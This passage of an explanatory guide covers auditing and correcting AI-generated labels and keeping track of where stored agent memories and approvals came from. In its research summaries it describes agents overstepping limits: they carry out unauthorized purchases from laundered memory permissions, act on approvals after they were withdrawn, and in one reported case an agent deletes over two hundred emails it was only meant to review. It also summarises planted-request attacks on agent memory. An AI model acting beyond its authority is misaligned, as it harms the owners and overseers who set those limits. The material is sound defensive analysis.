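*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02.

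For rare labels, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If an audit put the specificity at 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected share would be 1.4%, and at 99.5% it would be 2.5%. An audit of 300 ordinary reports can easily be off by half a percentage point, so the company needs a much larger audit before it can trust the corrected share.

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the total directly from audited items. Suppose the model labels 2,400 of the month's 10,000 reports "permissions". Engineers audit a random 500. They find 35 permission problems that the model labelled as something else, and 10 other reports that it wrongly labelled "permissions". Let *f* be 1 if the model chose "permissions" and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be the same for the engineers. The estimate is

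average of *f* over all reports + average of (*y* − *f*) over audited reports = 0.24 + (35 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.29.

The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.6 percentage points. With their 500 labels alone, the engineers would have had a margin of 4.0 points, and they would have needed nearly 1,200 labels to match the combined estimate. Using the model's labels therefore saved them from labeling about 700 more reports, even though the model is wrong on 9% of the audited ones. With a much worse model, the combined estimate could be less precise than one from the human labels alone.

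Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends the idea to audits that sample some items more heavily than others. In its simplest form it gives each report a corrected value,

*ỹ* = *f* + (*r* ÷ *π*) × (*y* − *f*),

where *π* is the chance that the audit would include the report, and *r* is 1 if it did and 0 if not. In the example *π* is 0.05, so each audited mistake counts 20 times, and the total is 2,400 + 20 × (35 − 10) = 2,900, the same 29%. If the engineers instead read 20% of the reports about the mobile app and 4% of the others, mistakes on app reports would count 5 times and other mistakes 25 times. The company can also use the corrected values to compare groups of customers or months.

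*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger et al., 2025) explains that the method stays valid however biased the model is, as long as each item's chance of being sampled is known and not close to zero. If the tracker closes some reports and never audits any of them, their chance is zero, so no formula can correct for errors in their labels.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues for keeping the model's probability for every category, rather than just a single label, when using human labels to correct the analysis.

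### Wrong conclusions from mostly right labels

A model that makes few errors can still produce a false finding if its error rate differs between the groups being compared. Suppose 10% of the reports from users of each of versions 6 and 7 of the invented software concern permissions. Version 7 has an error message that contains the word "access", so the model wrongly labels 4% of that version's other reports "permissions", compared with 1% for version 6. The monthly chart then shows 13.6% for version 7 and 10.9% for version 6. With 5,000 reports from each version, the difference would be highly significant on a standard test, even though the true rates are equal. The model labels nearly 98% of the reports correctly, and collecting more reports would only make the false finding look more certain.

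Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in another", once with the human labels and once with each model's.

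A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. When hypotheses with and without a real difference were weighted equally, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o, one of the best, had a false positive rate of 26% and a false negative rate of 32%. Error rates varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing.

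High accuracy helped less than one would expect. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant link between how closely people agreed on a task's labels and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference, and for 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A manager who tries several prompts and keeps the chart he likes best is doing the same thing, perhaps without realising it. Choosing the model and prompt before looking at the totals, and then keeping them, prevents this.

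The study uses a strict standard for a wrong conclusion. If the human labels give a result just inside the conventional limit for significance and the model's labels give one just outside it, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Errors were most common near that limit. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now. But random labels scored 53% on the same measure, so 31% is poor even after some allowance for results near the limit.

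Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With only 100 of them and no model, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% or more when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings to similar levels, but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points over the uncorrected mixture. That may be acceptable in research, where false discoveries mislead others, but a company looking for early signs of a growing fault might prefer some false alarms, provided somebody investigates them before acting.

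### The case for accepting labels without checking each one

Human labels are often not reliable enough to serve as a gold standard in these audits. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites two 2023 studies in which models did better than people. In one, ChatGPT outperformed paid online workers by about 25 percentage points at a thirtieth of the cost. In the other, GPT-4 classified political texts better than both experts and online workers. If the tracker's model mislabels 3% of reports and a hurried reviewer mislabels 6%, always using the reviewer's label would double the number of mistakes.

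*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person did, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. If the model significantly beats that standard for at least half of the people, it may replace them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt.

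A newer version of the test gives a more cautious picture. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and measure how the agreement among the three changes. Agreement is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, a fall larger than

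0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If people agree at 0.6, for example, the permitted fall is 0.04.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. In 49 of those 71, adding the model's label raised agreement, which suggests the model was better than one more person from the same pool. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of texts, and none passed on four other datasets. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed at 0.90, and adding the best model's labels lowered agreement to 0.61.

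Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one of the prompting methods. Overall, choosing the best prompt for each combination raised the pass rate to 47%. That figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts and keeping the one that passes creates the same problem as trying several thresholds.

One image dataset also had reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate models. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

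This is good evidence that a company can sometimes stop checking labels one by one, and the test is practical because about 100 items were often enough. But the test compares the model with a particular group of people. If those people agree with each other only slightly more than chance, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Passing also doesn't guarantee reliable totals, since Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed the original test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

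The tracker's categories feed a monthly chart, so passing the test, along with a small continuing audit, would be a sensible basis for accepting them automatically. For a label that triggers something serious, such as undoing code, matching an ordinary human labeller is too low a standard, because the company wouldn't let one person do that after a glance at a complaint.

### The RVL-CDIP audit

Software that searches stored labels for likely mistakes can fail badly as a cheap alternative to human audits, as an October 2026 audit of RVL-CDIP shows. RVL-CDIP is a standard dataset for testing document classifiers. Its 400,000 scanned pages all come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and are sorted into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Library staff, not a model, probably assigned the labels, but a model that makes consistent mistakes would cause the same difficulty.

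Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a hand check of every page. Seven student volunteers worked on it for about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Half of those pages fitted none of the 16 categories. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters, and 84% of the relabeled letters were really memos.

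They then ran confident learning, a widely used method for finding wrong labels, on the 40,000 pages reserved for testing. The method trains a model on the existing labels and flags those that conflict with the model's confident predictions. The human review had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or doubtful. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated 2% to 6% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The most accurate of the 11 models found the fewest wrong labels.

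Such methods assume that mistakes are rare and scattered. If memos are labelled as letters often enough, a model trained on those labels learns the same mistake, and a better model learns it more thoroughly. The clearest example is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The dataset contains hundreds of copies, most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy among the test pages as an advertisement, including the 11 labelled as something else.

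Between 40% and 57% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, several times the rate in the dataset as a whole. Reviewers can therefore use it to find mistakes, but not to determine how many remain.

A different team with different definitions would probably have reached a figure somewhat different from 10.5%. The dataset came without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and they say the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Reviewers' agreement on a sample from five categories was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

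Their experience also shows that a sample can underestimate the error rate. An earlier study by Larson and colleagues had estimated the rate from 16,000 training pages at 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review put the same figure at 9.0%, a difference larger than chance would explain. One possible reason is that reviewers notice some patterns only after seeing many pages of the same kind. For example, press releases appeared under both news articles and presentations, and reviewers noticed the imbalance only after reading many of each.

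The invented company would run into the same trouble if it trained its next model on the tracker's committed labels and then used it to look for mistakes in them. If the old model regularly labelled permission problems as "export", the new one would learn the same error. A random audit doesn't depend on what either model has learned. If 5% of the reports labelled "export" are really permission problems, an engineer who checks 59 of them against the permissions records has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

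## Storing labels so that they do not gain authority

An unchecked guess can end up being treated as fact if the tracker stores it carelessly. Suppose a customer of the invented company writes that search has been slow since Friday, and the model proposes change 9101 as a possible cause. The table shows how that guess moves through the company's records.

| Step | What the records now contain | What has gone missing |
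|---|---|---|
| The model reads the report | "Change 9101 may be the cause, going by the customer's dates" | nothing yet |
| A nightly job shortens the note | "Model's suggestion: cause is change 9101" | the doubt |
| A script copies the value into the cause field | "Cause: change 9101" | who suggested it, and from what |
| Three similar reports and a help article take over the value | four more records that name change 9101 | the fact that they are copies |
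| The model reads the next complaint about slow search | a proposal that cites the article and the reports as support | any sign that nobody tested the change |
| The company trains a new model on the stored causes | a model that tends to blame changes like 9101 | a record that someone could look up and correct |

Each of these steps is routine. The copying probably does the most damage, because people and models both tend to treat repetition as support. Suppose change 9101 initially has a 20% chance of being the cause, or odds of 1 to 4, and an independent source is three times as likely to name it if it is the cause as if it isn't. Five independent sources would raise the odds to 3⁵ ÷ 4, a probability of about 98%. But the five records here all repeat one guess, so they raise the odds only to 3 ÷ 4, a probability of about 43%.

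### What memory software does to a remark

Many AI agents keep notes between sessions using memory software, in which a language model rewrites conversations as short statements. *Manufactured Confidence*, published in June 2026 by an independent researcher, tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem. A user mentions in passing that a colleague has become an administrator, when she actually has the lowest level of access. Both products stored the claimed role as a flat fact in every trial, while a comparison store that kept each message word for word never did.

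These figures show how often a remark lost its source better than they show how often it lost its doubt. The test counted a remark as rewritten if the stored version gave Alice's role without a word such as "said" or "noted". The comparison store keeps the speaker's name by design, so it could hardly fail. The test messages were casual, but none contained a "maybe" or a "probably" about her role. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did include such words. For 12 invented people, Zep stored none of the "probably an admin" remarks as flat facts, but it stored 11 of the 12 rumours that way.

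An agent then used the stored memories to decide who could have access to what. The averages below are for five models.

| What the agent had to go on | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| The flat fact | 72% |
| The flat fact, tagged "unverified" | about 37% |
| The original message, tagged "unverified" | 17% |

The 72% is the highest possible rate of wrongful grants, because it is the share of requests that Alice's false role would cover and her real one would not. The tag therefore stopped only about half of the wrongful grants. The 17% is also less reassuring than it looks, because four of the models wrongly granted 6% or less while the fifth granted everything the false role allowed. Without the tag, word-for-word storage helped only one of the five models.

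A stronger instruction, telling the agent that the memory was unreliable and must not be trusted, brought wrongful grants to zero. But agents with that instruction also referred every request to a person when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they granted nothing wrongly and still made every decision themselves. The directory was always right, so this test doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date.

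The wording of the claim mattered more than its stated source. Writing "Alice is probably an admin" reduced wrongful grants on every model, but four of the five treated "reportedly an admin" exactly like a flat statement. They also accepted a claim that falsely cited "the system of record". Instructing the memory software to preserve doubts when it rewrites a message cut wrongful grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%. The instruction is easy to add and worth using, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who states a false claim with confidence.

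The same harm can occur without an attacker. In sessions where Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role, a change the software had no record of, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. The scenarios are invented and the percentages depend on the mix of requests, so they don't measure how often this happens in real companies. But with all five models, the agent wrongly granted some requests despite the tag, which is decent evidence that a warning stored beside a claim is a weak control when a model has to interpret it.

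### Permissions that memory creates

A stored permission is a label with unusually high authority. In one test case from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system that cannot grant permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory treats that line as a change to the permission, and a second model then orders $6,000 of refreshments.

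Their benchmark, EAL-BENCH, contains such cases in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and none of the cases involves an attacker. One model writes the memory from a history of messages, and another acts on it without seeing the history. Hidden code tracks what the history permits. Seven models filled the writing role and two filled the acting role.

When the writer updated structured records after each batch of messages, the memory falsely recorded permission for 45.4% of the unauthorized requests in finance, 25.9% in procurement and 10.5% in cybersecurity. Cerruti and colleagues replayed 390 trials in which the memory held a false permission, and the second model carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of them. When they corrected the memory and changed nothing else, it did so once. The second model acted properly on the records it had, so replacing it with a better one would hardly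 help.

How the writer maintained the memory made a large difference. The table shows the share of unauthorized requests that the second model carried out.

| How the writer produced the memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Structured records, updated batch by batch | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
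| Free text, updated batch by batch | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three batches | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

A memory writer that updates batch by batch receives only its previous memory and the new messages, so it carries an early mistake forward. Structured records did worse than free text here, so a database field may not be a safer place for a label, although code can inspect it.

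Rebuilding gave the writer up to three times as much input, and its benefit can fade fast. In one small procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the writer rebuilt the memory after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when it rebuilt earlier and then made two ordinary updates. For the tracker, this means keeping the original reports and test results, deriving summaries from those instead of from earlier summaries, and rebuilding shortly before anything important depends on the result.

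Cerruti and colleagues also fed the system's own actions back into its memory. After each request, they added a line to the history recording the second model's decision, and the writer updated the memory from it. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with 4 in a control that received neutral notices. Forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the system carried out legitimate requests 14.3 points less often than the control. The researchers couldn't trace which lines had displaced the genuine permissions.

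The tracker could make the same mistake with an entry such as "assigned to Documents", which records what the tracker did and isn't evidence that Documents was the right team. The tracker should keep its action log separate from the evidence the model reads.

The cases are synthetic, with only 8 to 16 histories per subject, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real company. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 news report of a related real incident, in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting when software shortened its context. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

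### A record for one label

The remedy is to store each label with its provenance: who or what produced it, from which evidence, when, and what has checked it since. The record below is for the blank PDF report, whose category the gate accepted after checking the permissions database.

| Field | Value | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Label | category "permissions", report 20417 | the model |
| Proposed by | model version, prompt version, second attempt | the tracker |
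| Time | Thursday, 10:02 | the tracker |
| Material the model read | the customer's report and facts 1 to 4 | the tracker |
| Evidence it rests on | fact 4, from the permissions database | the gate |
| Check passed | the account had no access at the time of the export | the gate |
| Status | committed | the gate |
| May trigger | routing to Accounts, monthly statistics | the gate, from the company's policy |
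| Valid until | the account's access changes, or 30 days pass | the gate |
| Used by | team label, reply to the customer, this month's chart | each program that reads the label |

The model can write only the first row and an explanation, which goes into a separate field that no program acts on. Its database account has no permission to change the rest. The status stays the same even if the explanation says "already verified by an engineer". An engineer who verifies a label records that from her own account, for the same reason that the gate looks up approvals in the approver's own record.

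The status needs only four values: proposed, committed, expired and withdrawn. A program that finds no status should treat the label as proposed. Other programs should store a reference to the label and look it up when they need it, because a copied value loses its status and isn't updated when the label is corrected.

### No more authority than the weakest source

Labels often rest on other stored values, so the tracker also needs a rule for derived claims. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, state it for agent memory. If a claim *q* rests on sources *o*₁ to *oₙ*, then

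authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*oₙ*)).

This extends the T and U marks from the earlier section to more than two levels. If the model combines the company's deployment record with a customer's dates and labels change 9101 as the cause, that conclusion has only the customer's authority until someone endorses it.

Xu and colleagues built the rule into a memory firewall, a program that sits between an agent's memory and its tools. The platform gives each memory one of six levels, from "unknown" and "external" at the bottom to "confirmed by the user" and "system" at the top. Reading requires only an external source, while making a purchase, sending an email or changing a password requires the user's confirmation. Before each action, code works out which memories support the action's details, such as the account or the recipient. If several memories might be the relevant one,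 the code uses the lowest trust level among them, so the user's confirmation of something unrelated can't authorize a stranger's request.

In the tests, an agent reads outside material that contains a planted request, a model condenses the material into memory, and a later task retrieves that memory. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93% of the attacks in the synthetic set succeeded without a defence. A filter that looked for suspicious content cut this to 20% but also blocked half of the actions the user had confirmed. The firewall stopped every attack in this set and allowed every confirmed action. It did equally well on memories derived from 3,680 web pages.

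The firewall's perfect score on attacks follows almost directly from its design, because the tests define an attack as a risky action that rests only on outside material, and the firewall refuses exactly such actions. The more informative results are that legitimate actions still worked and that each part of the firewall failed without the other. Without reliable provenance, the gate blocked every confirmed action in the synthetic set. With notes about sources written into the memory text but no gate, between 97% and 100% of the synthetic attacks succeeded against two smaller models. This agrees well with the weak effect of the "unverified" tag in *Manufactured Confidence*.

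Xu and colleagues also tested the firewall with damaged provenance data. When they removed 20% of the data, no attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed actions that went through fell to 81%. About 9% of attacks succeeded when they forged 10% of the confirmations, and about 11% succeeded when they understated the risk of 10% of the risky actions. The firewall also can't prevent harm if someone persuades the user to give a genuine confirmation, or if several low-risk actions add up to a harmful one.

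A stored permission can cite a source with enough authority and still misstate what that source said. Cerruti and colleagues tested a related defence that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant it. Forbidden actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% of unauthorized requests. In the remaining cases, the memory often cited the right manager but gave the wrong scope or dates, or left out that she had withdrawn the permission. Legitimate actions fell from 93% to 53%, because the filter removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message.

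Xu and colleagues partly solve the second problem by applying the rule to each claim separately. If a tracker note contains an engineer's test result and a customer's guess, the guess shouldn't lower the authority of the test result. This requires the record to link each source to the claim it supports, so a single list of sources at the bottom of the note isn't enough.

### Expiry and a fresh check before acting

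A label that was right when the gate accepted it can go out of date. If 2% of the invented company's components move to a different team each month, about 22% of ownership labels that were right at the start are wrong after a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215). Letting labels expire after two months keeps the share below 4%. An expired label becomes a proposal again. The tracker keeps it for the history and may show it to a person, but no program acts on it until the gate has checked it again.

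If the company knows which fact a label depends on, it can set the label to expire when that fact changes instead of on a fixed date. The "permissions" label on the blank PDF report should expire as soon as the account regains access, because any blank page after that needs another explanation.

Even an unexpired label needs to be checked again just before the script acts on it. Suppose an engineer shows at 14:00 that change 9101 slows the search, and endorses the cause label as grounds for undoing that change. At 14:20 a colleague releases another change that depends on 9101. At 14:30 the script relies on the endorsement, which predates the second change, and breaks the search entirely by undoing 9101.

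Real products have had this fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. In OpenClaw, for instance, a user's approval to run a script still applied after someone rewrote the script. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

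He then tested whether agents notice such changes by themselves. Each agent's instructions allowed an action only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs the agent finished by taking an unauthorized action.

| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could query the status |
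|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The first column is a little unfair to all the models, since more than half of the silent changes were invisible to the agents' tools. But the third column shows that offering a way to check isn't enough, because only GPT-5.6 Sol used it nearly every time. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models, provided it arrived before the agent acted.

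The check therefore belongs in the program that carries out the action. In Santos-Grueiro's design, that program makes the change and checks the approval in one indivisible step. It confirms that the approval is still active, that the facts behind it still hold, and that it covers exactly this action. If the check came earlier, someone could withdraw the approval before the change was made. Compared with a more direct authorization check, this design added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

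All these facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose one engineer approves a fix for version 7 of a component, and another approves it for version 8, the current version, but later withdraws her approval. The approval for version 7 is still live. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval for the current version would go ahead, although nobody now approves the fix for version 8. Giving each approval its own number and requiring every fact to carry that number prevents this error.

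If approvals are stored in a different system from the component that acts on them, checking an approval and acting on it can't be one indivisible step. The approvals system can instead issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. If the approval is later withdrawn, the permit can still be used until it expires, so the company should set the expiry time according to how long it could tolerate acting on a withdrawn approval.

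### Withdrawing a label and everything built on it

When an engineer finds that change 9101 had nothing to do with the slow search, correcting one field does not update the help article or the three similar reports. The tracker has to follow the links in its provenance records from the withdrawn label to everything based on it.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give rules for this. They treat the records as a network in which each claim points back to its sources, and those sources to theirs, until the trail ends at original material such as a customer's message or a test result. If *R*(*u*) and *R*(*v*) are the sets of original material behind two records *u* and *v*, the records count as independent only if

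*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

The help article and the three reports all trace back to one customer's complaint, so by this test they count as one source. A record with no traceable origin can't count as independent support.

A claim survives a withdrawal if at least one of its sets of supporting sources remains complete. The article rests only on the withdrawn label, so it no longer stands. But suppose one of the three reports also has its own test, in which an engineer ran the search with and without change 9101 and saw a difference. That report's label still stands because the test supports it. He and Yu add a note of the withdrawal and delete nothing, so an auditor can still see what the company believed in March and why it acted as it did.

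Fixing the records also doesn't reverse what the company did because of them. For each withdrawn label, somebody has to go through the "used by" field and decide whether to reopen a report, restore a change or write to a customer again.

There is little evidence that any of this works in practice. He and Yu checked their rules on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. The rules let through none of the 19 unsupported claims and kept all five supported ones, whereas a simpler rule that checked only source tags let through 18 of the 19. But their program does not follow the full network of sources, so the part that matters most for withdrawals is specified but not implemented. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that classified 683 papers, found plenty of work on keeping bad material out of an agent's stored state but little on repairing what had already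 been derived from such material. The tracker's builders should test a withdrawal themselves by planting a false label in a copy of the system, letting it spread for a week, and counting what the procedure fails to find.

### When organisations copy each other's labels

Tracing a label gets much harder once it leaves the company. The antivirus industry ran into this problem long before anyone used language models for labeling. Antivirus companies label files as harmful or harmless, and many share files and verdicts through VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of scanners.

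Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky Lab described an experiment in a February 2010 post, *On the way to better testing*. The company created 20 harmless files, set its own scanner to report 10 of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' scanners were also reporting those 10 as malicious.

Kalkuhl conceded that some of the other scanners may have flagged the files because their own rules were too aggressive. The account also comes from a blog post by a company with a commercial interest in showing that its rivals copied. Even so, the result is hard to explain without much copying. Someone who looked up one of those files would have seen what appeared to be 15 expert opinions but was really a single, deliberately false one.

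People can also use the same mechanism to cause harm deliberately. In 2015, Reuters reported claims by two former employees that Kaspersky had secretly tricked competitors into flagging important harmless files as malicious. Kaspersky denied the claims.

A company that receives labels from outside should store them as proposals and give them no more authority than any other outside claim, even if many organisations agree on them. When it sends out its own labels, it should include their status and origin so that the recipient can at least tell a tested cause from a model's guess. The recipient may drop that information, and if the company later withdraws a label, the notice will not reach copies made from the recipient's copy.

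### Training a model on its own labels

The case in the last row of this section's opening table is the hardest to repair. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled item and that then serves as training data. Training on pseudo-labels is popular because human labels are expensive and unlabelled items are plentiful.

A classifier usually trains by reducing the penalty −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the label in the training data. Suppose the tracker's model gives "export" a probability of 60% for a complaint about blank pages, and the company stores "export" as the right answer and trains the model on it. The penalty is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and training can reduce it only by making the model more confident in "export". This happens whether or not "export" is right, because the label adds no information the model didn't already have.

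Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that image classifiers learn their own mistakes in this way. They reduced the problem by blending training images and including some human-labelled examples in every batch. *FixMatch* (2020) used a pseudo-label only if the model was at least 95% confident, and trained the model to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy of the image. With 250 human labels, it reached about 95% accuracy on a standard test with ten categories. Training on a model's own labels can therefore work very well, at least where confident mistakes are rare.

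In 2025, *TTRL*, by Zuo and colleagues, applied the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The method has a model answer each problem many times, takes the most common answer as the label, and rewards the model for matching it. This more than doubled one model's score on a set of competition problems, without any human labels. The most common answer can be right even if most of the answers are wrong. For example, if a model gives the correct answer, 12, four times out of ten and six different wrong answers the other times, the label is 12.

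However, this training rewards agreement, and a model can learn to agree with itself without being right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that such training at first worked nearly as well as training on the true answers. With longer training, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give consistent answers regardless of the problem.

Some of the early gains may also have little to do with the labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the improvement on a math test.

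| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24 |
| Random choice | 21 |

The second row shows a large gain from self-labelling, but the model gained nearly as much from rewards that contained no correct information, apparently because almost any training of this kind brought out skills it already had. Models from other families often gained nothing from the false rewards. If a company's tracker model improves after training on its own labels, the company should therefore repeat the training with shuffled labels before crediting the labels for the improvement.

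Current pipelines often mix model-made and human labels. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (Macalaba and Solatorio, 2026) describes a World Bank pipeline that finds mentions of datasets in research papers. Language models write artificial training passages and label how each one uses the dataset. In another step, a language model reviews extracted mentions and marks each one "keep" or "remove" before retraining. A smaller model trains first on the artificial passages, then on a set that includes human-labelled passages.

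Macalaba and Solatorio report consistent gains over earlier systems, and they rightly tested on documents that people had annotated. However, the review step can remove a false mention but can't add one that the first model missed, so the retrained model may learn to miss the same kinds of mention. Using a larger model doesn't by itself prevent this, because the RVL-CDIP audit showed that a better model can learn a consistent mistake more thoroughly than a worse one.

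Chen and colleagues cite findings that agents learning from their own experience can become less safe even from harmless tasks.

The provenance record makes a cautious version of self-training practical. The tracker can train only on labels recorded as checked against independent evidence or a blind review. Some kinds of report are easier to check than others, so these labels won't be a fair sample of all reports, and the company should add labels from its random audits. It should also set aside some of the audited reports for testing and never train on them. Otherwise the new model's score will partly measure how well it has memorized the old model's answers.

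The company also needs to record which labels each model was trained on. If an auditor later finds that 400 of them were wrong, marking them as withdrawn does not change a model already trained on them. The company has to retrain the model without those labels and recheck everything the faulty version labelled.
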